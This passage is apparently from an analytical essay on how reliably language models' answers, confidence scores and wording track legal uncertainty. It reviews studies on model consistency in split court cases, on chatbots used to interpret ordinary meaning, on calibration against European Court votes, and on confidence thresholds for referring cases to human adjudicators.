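When Claude gave the same answer to a question all 20 times, that answer matched the court's at most about 59% of the time, and probably closer to 53%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme don't report accuracy separately for these stable answers, but the limit follows from their totals. Claude matched the court in 5,289 of its 10,000 answers, and it was stable on 447 of the 500 questions. Even if it had matched the court only once in 20 on each of the other 53 questions, its stable answers would have matched about 59% of the time.

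The researchers describe Claude and GPT-4o as slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about one point. They got that margin by counting 20 near-copies of one answer as 20 separate observations. With 500 questions, it should be about four points, and then none of the three models clearly differs from a coin toss. This may not reflect the models' ability, because the researchers told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, which could have removed whatever decided the case.

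Claude and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 79% of answers, far more often than they agreed with the court. Their agreement is poor evidence that either was right, since they may share a bias from similar training or the same summary.

### Newer models

The developers have since replaced all of these models. The closest thing to a repeat is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). They took five of the 500 questions and added ten recent split decisions from England and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then decided the cases. The facts stayed the same while the arguments changed.

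Each advocate model appeared on both sides of every case at random, so if judges ruled only on the merits, each advocate would win half the time. When the best advocate met the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases, depending on the judge. With the largest Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges, it won between 66% and 79%.

Some of this variation is appropriate, because good arguments at a hearing should be able to change the result. A low figure doesn't prove good judgment either, since a model that always favoured whichever party argued first would seem impossible to persuade. But a confidence score from repeated runs with one set of briefs would not reflect any variation caused by different arguments.

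*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a test of exact repetition outside law, in which eight models judged each reply to online posts three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs for 89.8% of the items, and MiniMax-M2.5 for only 58.5%. GPT-5.5 was slightly less consistent than the much older GPT-4o-mini (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835 against 0.900, where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures aren't directly comparable with the legal ones, because three runs are far less likely than 20 to reveal inconsistency. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and 20 runs only 12%.

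### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

American judges often read a statute or contract by its ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta has asked chatbots for help with this. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. In a separate opinion, Newsom argued that because models learn from text ranging from novels to gossip, they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words.

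Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" the victim, and noticed that a model's answers varied slightly when he repeated the question. Techdirt, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that the variation "initially spooked me", though he later found it unremarkable. Newsom suggests that whatever the answers have in common may be the core of the ordinary meaning. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) builds on this idea by proposing that interpreters generate many answers and sort them into categories. Engel and McAdams (2024) also argue that a distribution of replies is better evidence than the single answer a model ranks highest.

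This is a reasonable response to instability because people disagree about what words cover, and a good instrument should pick up some of that disagreement. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested at oral argument that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. The question is whether a spread of model answers resembles the results of such a poll.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not ready for the bench*, which they expanded into *Prompting from the bench* (2026). They used 138 short insurance disputes, each already judged by about 30 Americans. In one, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". The researchers asked fifteen models, ranging in size from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whether each policyholder was covered.

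The researchers worded each question in nine ways that shouldn't change the verdict. They asked "yes or no?" and "no or yes?", asked whether the model agreed that the person was not covered, and offered the two verdicts as options A and B in both orders. They then compared the probabilities the model gave each verdict.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. For Llama-70B, a large downloadable model, the share of disputes in which it favoured coverage changed by about 45 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that the person was not covered, rather than whether it agreed that the person was covered.

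Requiring the same verdict under all nine wordings is a strict standard. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which also confuses people. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. But awkward wordings don't explain all of the inconsistency, since even without the four most disruptive ones, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

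Three of the smaller models each gave the same answer in all 138 disputes under the plain yes-or-no wording. Two of them always answered that the person was covered. This matched the human majority in 84 disputes (61%), but there was no sign that the facts affected their answers.

GPT-4 came closest to the human readers. With its best wording, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the person was covered (R² = 0.60). Purushothama and colleagues predicted the human majority from these probabilities 83% of the time, but they used the human answers to choose the cut-off. Only 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered, while GPT-4 gave coverage a probability of about 0.92.

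### Does the case for consulting models survive?

Fourteen of the 15 models had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument rests on how much text models are trained on, and the results suggest that training on text alone is not enough. The results are weaker evidence about the chatbots that judges now use. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly consistent across wordings but still diverged from human readers. Models' sensitivity to wording may be decreasing faster than their disagreement with people.

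Scholars also disagree about how much rewording changed models' answers. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found considerable instability in the answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses his figures for GPT-4.1 and finds that the verdict changed on at most 3% of paraphrases in two disputes and on 2% to 9% in a third. Verdicts were close to evenly split only in the other two. All five disputes came from heavily contested litigation.

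I think this reply is half right and supports paraphrasing as a confidence measure more than it supports asking a chatbot once.

A judge who asks a model the same question in thousands of different wordings can see whether its answer is stable. A near-even split would warn her against relying on any one answer, but she can't detect it by asking once. A litigant can exploit this. For example, a party who wants a court to find insurance coverage can try different wordings until one produces that answer, then show the court only that one.

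Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases, and concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no calibrated indication of when it is wrong. Both can be right, because a tool may do as well as the courts on average and still be a poor guide in a particular case.

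Models vary too little, which is the harder problem for the polling idea. *Generative Gap Filling* reports much more disagreement among people than among models, and presents the models' convergence as a strength. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that the models' answers tended to align with people's but clustered more tightly. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one 94% of the time. If 60 of 100 people would call the trampoline landscaping and a model says so in 98 runs out of 100, the judge learns the majority view but not that 40 people disagreed, which may matter most when the dispute is about whether a term is ambiguous.

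### Does the wording show how steady an answer is?

Few users will repeat a question ten times, so it would help if a model wrote tentatively when its answer was likely to change. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, call this match faithfulness. They measured it for each step of the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer:

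$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Here $D$ is how firmly the model words the step, from 0 to 1, and $C$ is its confidence in the step. If $D$ is 0.9 but the step recurs only 40% of the time, $F$ is 0.5.

To measure recurrence, the researchers kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how firm the wording was, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings on short texts. The researchers also estimated $C$ from token probabilities and from the model's internal activations.

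Two downloadable reasoning models gave these results on 1,000 questions from LegalBench.

| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 82% |
| Firmness of wording | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Recurrence of steps | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Faithfulness | 0.68 | 0.71 |

For DeepSeek-R1-8B, average firmness and average recurrence differ by 0.08, but its faithfulness of 0.68 implies a typical gap of about 0.3 on individual steps. The model must have worded some steps too firmly and others too tentatively, and these errors cancelled in the averages.

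A faithfulness of 0.7 is also less impressive than it looks. If a model worded every step at a firmness of 0.65, and the steps' recurrence was spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would score about 0.73 even though its tone carried no information. This comparison is rough because Gani and colleagues average their scores in a more complicated way, but their correlations also suggest that firmness reflects recurrence poorly. Across all their tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 for whole reasoning texts. Firmness correlated much more strongly with token probabilities, at 0.63, so the result depends heavily on which kind of confidence one expects the wording to reflect.

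Firm wording was no better a guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B's firmness was 0.67 on the legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time.

Training a model to reason at length can make it sound more careful without lowering its confidence. On graduate-level science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on long worked solutions scored 0.46 for firmness, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version, but its confidence, measured by token probabilities, was slightly higher. Its reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction, which a reader could easily mistake for doubt.

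Gani and colleagues tried prompts that asked models to match their wording to their confidence, including one that told the model it was good at judging its own certainty. The prompts improved accuracy but hardly changed average faithfulness.

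## Does a model's uncertainty rise in cases that divide judges?

A low confidence score can mean that the model lacks knowledge, or that the law itself allows more than one answer. For most of its history, the European Court of Human Rights gave people six months to complain after their last domestic decision, but since February 2022 the limit has been four months. A model trained mostly on older text may give each figure a probability near 0.5, even though judges would all agree on the current limit. In one case, the Court's Grand Chamber held by nine votes to eight that a state had not violated the right to a fair trial. A reader who put the chance of a violation at 0.5 before that judgment would have been about right, and more reading wouldn't have improved her estimate much.

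Only the fair-trial case is legally difficult, because someone who knew all the materials would still be in doubt. Legal theorists have long distinguished such cases from easier ones. H. L. A. Hart said that a case falls in a rule's "penumbra" when the rule's words neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. Neil MacCormick separated clear cases, which a judge can settle by applying the rule to the facts, from those in which the judge must also justify her choice of rule or interpretation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes checking legal arguments by formal proof, but accepts that some arguments in the penumbra can be neither proved nor disproved.

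*Generative Gap Filling* argues that lawyers and judges can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to be sceptical of the model. This works when the model lacks knowledge that a lawyer can look up, but in hard cases it works only if the model's uncertainty rises where judges disagree.

### Why one score mixes the two

Suppose ten copies of a model are each trained on slightly different text. When asked whether the time limit is four months, five copies give a probability of 0.99 and five give 0.01. When asked about the fair-trial case, all ten give 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both questions.

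With all ten copies, an analyst could tell the questions apart by using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5. The entropy of the average answer is 0.69 for both questions. The average entropy of the individual copies is 0.06 for the time limit and 0.69 for the fair-trial case. The difference, 0.63 for the time limit and zero for the fair-trial case, measures how much the copies contradict each other, which is a sign of missing knowledge.

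A user with one model sees only the 0.5. Even the ten copies can mislead, because if they were all trained on the same outdated textbooks, the gaps they share will look like unsettled law.

Models can also do worse on questions lawyers find easy than on questions lawyers find hard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) graded models' answers to questions at three levels of legal complexity, and the models did best on the middle level. They scored lowest on two tasks classed as simple, naming the judge who decided a case (an average of 0.24 out of 1) and saying whether a legal norm exists (0.28). They scored 0.43 on balancing competing principles, the sort of task that divides courts. They also did poorly on some complex tasks, such as identifying the central legal basis of a decision (0.31). A model whose confidence perfectly matched its accuracy on these questions would be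 more confident about balancing principles than about naming the judge.

One could try to separate the two causes by giving the model more information and seeing whether its uncertainty shrinks. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, using 102,721 American civil cases. They used a language model to extract facts from the filings, then trained a conventional statistical model to forecast whether the plaintiff in each case would win, lose or settle. One version used only basic information, such as the area of law and the type of parties. A fuller version added the text of the filings, the results of similar earlier cases, and the records of the judge and law firms.

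Lera and colleagues sorted about 140,000 test documents into fifteen groups by the entropy of the fuller version's forecast. In the most certain group, the two versions disagreed on 3% of documents, and the fuller version was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the least certain group, they disagreed on 45%, and the extra information gave no advantage. Part of this pattern follows from sorting by the fuller version's own certainty.

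Lera and colleagues decline to call the remaining uncertainty legal indeterminacy, because it could equally come from facts that never reach the court record, such as what the parties know privately.

### Split votes at the European Court

The most direct test compares a model with the votes of real judges. For *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An applicant to the Court alleges that a state violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges vote on each article separately, so the study's unit is a pair of one case and one alleged article. The judges split on about 7% of the 17,604 pairs. Most cases that reach a full vote go to a chamber of seven judges, and a single judge dissented in about 60% of the chambers' split votes.

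Xu and colleagues took LegalBERT, an existing small language model built from legal text, and trained it to read the facts of a case and the alleged articles and predict which articles the Court found violated. They trained it on cases decided between 2001 and 2016 and tested it on 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019. LegalBERT classifies text and can't write answers, so its confidence is the probability it assigns to each outcome.

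They then measured human calibration, which is the match between a model's probabilities and the way the judges divided. Their measure, DistCE, comes from Baan and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{DistCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\,|q_c - p_c|$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of judges who voted for outcome $c$, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for it. DistCE ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst score. With two outcomes, it is the gap between the share of judges who found a violation and the model's probability of a violation.

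Suppose six of seven judges find a violation, a share of 0.86.

| Model's probability of a violation | DistCE |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 |

A score that compares a model's confidence with the judges' 6–1 vote penalizes near-certainty in the majority's answer only slightly. It penalizes equal confidence in both answers more, and confidence in the dissenter's answer most. A model that matched the vote exactly would give the majority's answer a probability of about 86%, but a calibration test that counts that answer as correct would rate the model underconfident.

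These are LegalBERT's results on the test cases, averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of predicted violations that were real with the share of real violations that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. Xu and colleagues calculated F1 for each article, counting only cases in which the applicant had alleged a violation of that article, and then averaged the scores across articles.

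| | Unanimous (1,463 pairs) | Split (112 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.693 | 0.537 |
| ECE | 0.233 | 0.299 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| DistCE | 0.251 | 0.410 |
| DistCE after temperature scaling | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| DistCE after training on vote shares | 0.247 | 0.407 |

LegalBERT's F1 was about 16 points lower on split pairs than on unanimous ones, while its ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was only about 7 points higher. If accuracy fell roughly as far as F1, average confidence also fell, but by less than accuracy did. That would be the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in chatbots. This inference is rough because F1 is not accuracy and the study does not report average confidence for the two groups.

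### Good calibration, poor match with the judges

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.030 on unanimous pairs and 0.080 on split ones. By the usual standard, the repair worked.

Temperature scaling worked by lowering the model's confidence. The best-fitting temperature was about 5.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.70 and one of 0.95 into 0.63. This lower confidence is reasonable for a model that is often wrong, but the judges were rarely so divided. On a unanimous pair, DistCE equals the probability the model gave to the outcome no judge chose, and scaling raised this from 0.25 to 0.37 on average.

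Scaling lowered DistCE on split pairs from 0.410 to 0.283, but Xu and colleagues don't consider this progress towards matching the judges, because the scaled probabilities are bunched in the middle and fewer of them closely match the actual votes.

A model that answered 0.5 to everything would score 0.36 on a 6–1 vote, 0.21 on a 5–2 vote and 0.07 on a 4–3 vote. If 60% of the split pairs were 6–1, its average would fall between 0.24 and 0.30, depending on how the rest divided. The scaled LegalBERT's average is inside that range, so on split votes it did about as well as a model that always answered 0.5.

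DistCE also measures a mix of human calibration and accuracy. On the same assumption, a model that was always completely certain of the majority's answer would score between 0.20 and 0.26 on split pairs, far better than the unscaled LegalBERT's 0.410. Much of LegalBERT's distance from the judges must therefore come from favoring the minority's answer, which is a different error from being too certain when judges disagree.

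Xu and colleagues also trained a version on vote shares, so the training target for a 6–1 vote was 0.86 instead of 1. This slightly improved the model's match with the judges and made fewer of its predictions extreme, but its F1 on split pairs fell from 0.537 to 0.462. Only about 7% of the training pairs had a split vote, so the targets for the rest did not change. The law had also changed between the training and test cases, and a question that divided the Court in 2010 may have been settled by 2018.

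### Harder as a group, but not in order

To measure how difficult each pair was for the model, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of LegalBERT with the text left blank, so that it could learn only how often each outcome occurs. The difficulty score compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the actual outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{PVI} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{with facts}}(y)}{p_{\text{without facts}}(y)}$$

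A high score marks an easy pair, one where reading the facts helped the model a lot. The average was 0.77 for unanimous pairs, so the facts typically multiplied the probability the model gave to the true outcome by about 1.7. The average for split pairs was −0.12, so the model that read the facts did slightly worse than its twin, which did not. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

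LegalBERT's difficulty score was higher for split cases as a group, but within the split pairs it hardly tracked how evenly the judges had divided. Its correlation with the entropy of the vote was −0.068, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), so the score did not usefully distinguish 6–1 decisions from 4–3 ones.

With 112 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.26 and 0.12, so the test rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. A chamber of seven can also split in only three ways, and most of its splits are 6–1, which leaves little variation for any score to correlate with.

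The score has a more practical limitation. Calculating it requires the actual outcome, so a lawyer can't use it on a pending case.

LegalBERT is also from an earlier generation than today's chatbots. The study left out large language models because researchers had not agreed on how to measure their calibration. Xu and colleagues doubt that classifiers like theirs should be used in court, because earlier work had shown that such systems relied on surface patterns with no legal relevance.

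### Do newer models hesitate where lawyers disagree?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested chatbots only on split decisions, so they had no unanimous cases for comparison. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to allowing that comparison, though it uses disagreement among annotators, not judges. Its benchmark covers 110 United States Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training answered fourteen questions about each opinion, such as whether it follows a law's text or its purpose. For each question they could pick either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say".

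Ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions. All ten chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. The models also did worse on topics where the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed with each other least (51% of the time) on whether an opinion favours treating everyone the same or correcting for disadvantage, and the models agreed with the annotators only 48% of the time on that question.

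This is the best evidence so far that a current model hesitates more when experts disagree, but part of the pattern results from the answer format. There were only three options, so when all three annotators gave different answers, one of them must have chosen "hard to say", and the models were partly matching that annotator. The two-to-one splits are more convincing because they can occur without anyone choosing "hard to say".

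Seven of the ten models disagreed with annotators most often by answering "hard to say" where the annotator had picked a side. The other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often picked the opposite side.

Judging whether an opinion is textualist is also different from deciding who should win. Zheng and colleagues tested the models on outcomes too, giving them the facts and the central legal question but no opinion. The models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court 57% of the time. At least one justice dissented in every case, so skill at legal reasoning is an unlikely explanation, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the result mostly to recall. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme disguised their split cases, older models matched the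 court about half the time.

If a model learned a case's outcome in training, its confidence in that outcome doesn't show how uncertain it would be about a new case that divides judges. A fair test needs cases disguised so that the model can't recognize them, or cases decided after its training ended.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice, built from the justice's earlier opinions, and asked how that justice would answer. For justices who had dissented, the models' accuracy rose from 9% to 41%. The models still gave the Court's answer for about 59% of the dissents, so asking a model about each judge in turn would overestimate how often a bench is unanimous.

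### Do models think longer about hard questions?

The number of tokens a reasoning model generates before answering is another possible sign of difficulty. If a model writes more when a question is hard, a user could infer uncertainty from the length even when the answer is worded confidently.

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this on trade-secret disputes. A lawyer who wants a court to depart from an earlier case looks for a distinction, a difference in the facts that could justify a different result. Suppose a company lost an earlier case because it had taken no security measures. A second company took none either, but its former employee knew the information was confidential. That knowledge is a distinction in the second company's favour, and it is significant if the opponent can't point to anything in the earlier case that served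 the same purpose.

Each model received 253 problems at each of three levels. At the first level, it listed the distinctions, which all the models did perfectly. At the second, it judged what role a given distinction could play in an argument. At the third, it had to find all the significant distinctions. The best model, Qwen3 in thinking mode, did this 34% of the time. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens at the second and third levels.

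| Model | Second level, right answers | Second level, wrong answers | Third level, right answers | Third level, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |

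At the second level, GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on its wrong answers than on its right ones. The difference was tiny for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens on its wrong answers, although the researchers describe the pattern as consistent. GPT-5's figure is also based on only about 20 errors, since it got 92% of the second-level problems right.

The researchers interpret the extra length as wasted effort, in which a model repeats its reasoning without noticing that it has gone wrong. Another possible explanation is that harder problems both take longer and produce more errors. The averages fit both explanations. The cause hardly matters to a user who wants a warning sign, but she would need to know how well length separates right answers from wrong ones in individual cases, which averages don't show. She also couldn't compare lengths between models. Qwen3 used three times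 as many tokens as GPT-5 at the second level and was right less often.

Each of these problems has a settled answer, which the researchers computed with a program that encoded the rules. Long reasoning here means the problem is laborious for the model, like a long sum. We don't yet know whether reasoning also gets longer on questions that divide judges.

### How good a measure is a vote?

All of this assumes that a divided bench marks a hard case and a unanimous one an easy case. But a panel can fairly often be unanimous by chance when the court as a whole is split. Suppose seven judges hear a case in which 80% of all the judges on their court would find a violation. If the seven voted independently, they would be unanimous about 21% of the time. At 90% support, they would be unanimous about 48% of the time. Judges also discuss a case before voting, which probably brings their views closer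 together.

A recorded vote is an equally rough target for human calibration. If seven judges drawn at random vote 6–1, the share of the whole court that would agree with the majority could plausibly range from 42% to nearly 100%. A model that gave the majority's outcome a probability of 0.70 might be closer to the whole court's split than one that gave it 0.86, but the first would score worse on DistCE.

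Lone dissents can also reflect who sat on the case. The panel includes a judge from the accused state, and Xu and colleagues cite research showing that these national judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the Court finds a violation. So a 6–1 vote with the national judge as the lone dissenter may be weak evidence that the law was unclear.

A unanimous case can also be new and difficult. Each year the European Court selects "key cases", which often raise complex or novel issues. Xu and colleagues expected more disagreement in these cases but found slightly less, with an average vote entropy of 0.48 compared with 0.50 for other cases. Legal experts suggested that the Court chooses key cases after the judgment and prefers ones on which the judges agreed, because a contested ruling gives poor guidance to later applicants.

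About 93% of votes were unanimous, so an average over all votes would be below 0.05, and the figures near 0.5 must come from split votes alone. When judges divided on a key case, they divided slightly less evenly than on other cases. The figures don't show whether judges divide more or less often on key cases.

The other comparisons suggest that context matters more than novelty. Votes were more evenly split when the accused state was an established democracy (0.51 against 0.48) and when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group (0.62 against 0.50), a term the Court has never defined. The evidence on vulnerability is weaker than reported, because the published t-value of −1.89 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the printed 0.006. The size of the bench made no significant difference.

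American research has the same problem with votes. According to Lera and colleagues, Fischman showed in 2021 that the share of an appeal court's cases that are easy cannot be estimated from dissent rates. Judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard. Economic models of litigation predict the opposite, because parties who can foresee the result should settle, leaving the courts with the doubtful disputes. Lera and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Sheppard and colleagues that measured difficulty by judges' own ratings. Unlike vote counts, ratings can identify unanimous cases that were hard, so they would be a better standard for assessing a model's uncertainty where judges are willing to provide them.

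## How well can a confidence threshold pick the cases that need a human adjudicator?

A court can share work with a model without knowing exactly how hard each case is, as long as it can separate the cases the model may decide from those a judge must see. The obvious way to separate them is to set a confidence threshold, let the model decide every case where its confidence meets the threshold, and send the rest to a judge. Researchers call this selective prediction.

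*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea of a confidence threshold to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read printed characters. Chow showed that such a machine does best to reject a character when no reading of it is probable enough.

Two numbers describe how a selective system performs. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the model decides case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e_i$ be 1 if its answer is wrong. Over $N$ cases,

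$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

For the imaginary model that gave 100 legal answers at confidence 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, lowering the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Cases decided | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 19 | 80% | 24% | 11% |
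| 0.60 | 100 | 29 | 100% | 29% | 29% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and a smaller area under it means a better system. A perfect ranking would put all 71 right answers ahead of the 29 wrong ones, so the model could decide 71 cases without an error.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the gap between a real curve and the perfect one to five causes. The model may be too weak for the task, its scores may rank cases badly, the set of test cases may be too small, or the new cases may differ from the old. The fifth cause is noise in the outcomes, which no improvement to the model removes. In law, that would include cases that another panel would have decided the other way.

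### The cost rule

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong decision is compared with the trouble of a review. Say a wrong automatic decision costs $c_{\text{err}}$, a review costs $c_{\text{rev}}$, and the reviewer always gets the case right. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, deciding automatically costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{err}}$ on average. That is cheaper than a review when

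$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{err}} < c_{\text{rev}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}}.$$

If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the model should decide only when $p$ is above 0.90.

The rule depends on how accurately the confidence score estimates $p$. In the 100-answer example, the 50 answers marked 0.95 pass the threshold. Their scores imply an average cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 reviews per case, half the cost of reviewing them. But ten of the 50 are wrong, so the actual cost is 0.20 × 10 = 2 reviews per case. Reviewing the other 50 cases brings the total cost to the equivalent of 150 reviews, compared with 100 for reviewing every case.

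Correcting the scores stops the loss but produces no saving. The top group's corrected score is 0.80, so no case passes the 0.90 threshold, every case goes to a person, and the total cost is 100. A model with the same 71 right answers and a perfect ranking could decide those 71 cases and send the other 29 to review, for a total cost of 29.

Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that if a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the model decides the same cases at a given coverage and makes the same errors. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two possible answers. In their tests on image recognition, it greatly reduced the ECE but hardly moved the risk-coverage curve. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because the average ranks cases differently from any one network. Most of their experiments used images, and their look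 at language models was preliminary.

Errors in opposite directions may also do different amounts of harm, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. A benefits agency might decide that a wrongful refusal is as bad as twenty human reviews, because the claimant may lose her home, and that a wrongful payment is as bad as five. The agency should then let the model refuse a claim only when the model's confidence is above 0.95, but let it approve one above 0.80.

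Because reviewers also make mistakes, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) treats the fixed review cost as a special case. If a reviewer gets 5% of referred cases wrong and an error costs as much as ten reviews, each referral costs the equivalent of 1.5 reviews, and the confidence threshold for referral falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

A single threshold also treats all doubtful cases the same way. *Cherry-pick Override* separates two reasons for withholding a verdict, missing evidence and conflicting evidence, and points out that one confidence scale can't represent both. An adjudicator would handle them differently, since a clerk can write to ask for a payslip the claimant forgot to attach, while two payslips that contradict each other may require a hearing.

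### Early tests on European Court cases

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of selective prediction in legal language processing. They used about 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, divided by date as in Xu and colleagues' study of split votes. The models were small classifiers of the same generation as LegalBERT, so the absolute performance figures are outdated, but the results are still useful because the study varied one design choice at a time.

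Santosh and colleagues combined five pre-trained models, four ways of calculating confidence and four ways of training, which made 80 versions of the system for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict which articles of the Convention the applicant had invoked, which ones the Court found violated, and which ones it found violated when the model was also given the allegations. Each version made a separate prediction for each of 14 articles, and each article had its own confidence threshold. A system like this could decide an applicant's fair-trial complaint and refer her family-life complaint in the same case to a human.

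BERT, which was pre-trained on general English, was the worst of the five models at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. Legal pre-training helped, but surprisingly, the best of the three smaller legal models at this was InCaseLawBERT, which was pre-trained on Indian and American judgments and had seen no European Court text. It was also the least accurate of the five. LegalBERT, which had the largest share of European Court text, was the worst of the three at ranking its errors. Santosh and colleagues suspect that a model trained heavily on the Court's documents learns incidental patterns that correlate with violations, and that these make it overconfident. They couldn't train models from scratch to test this, and the models also differ in other ways.

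A court that chose the most accurate of the five models would have picked LexLM-large, the largest, which was overconfident on the two harder tasks.

The confidence score that takes the least computing is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. Santosh and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times on the same case, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and uses the average or spread of the results as the confidence score. All three versions of dropout beat the simpler score on every task but required more computing.

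The most successful training method penalized the model whenever it was more confident in a worse prediction than in a better one. This improved the ranking on all three tasks without reducing accuracy. Training the model directly to lower ECE made both the ranking and the accuracy worse. Santosh and colleagues attribute this to ECE sorting answers into groups, which leaves training without a smooth gradient. They describe several of these results as better or worse "calibration", but all three of their selective measures depend on the order of the scores, so we can't tell from them whether the cost rule would work.

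In all work on these judgments, the models read the published statement of facts. Santosh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that courts often finalise that text only once they know the outcome. A court assigning cases would instead have the application and the parties' submissions, and these experiments don't show how well the same confidence scores would sort cases based on those documents.

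### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen from past cases can be wrong by chance, particularly if there were few. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, accounts for this exactly. It doesn't improve the underlying model, and according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it works best when the user already has a model that predicts well and wants to measure its uncertainty.

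The method returns a set of possible answers instead of one. In the common "split" version, which *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out, the analyst works as follows:

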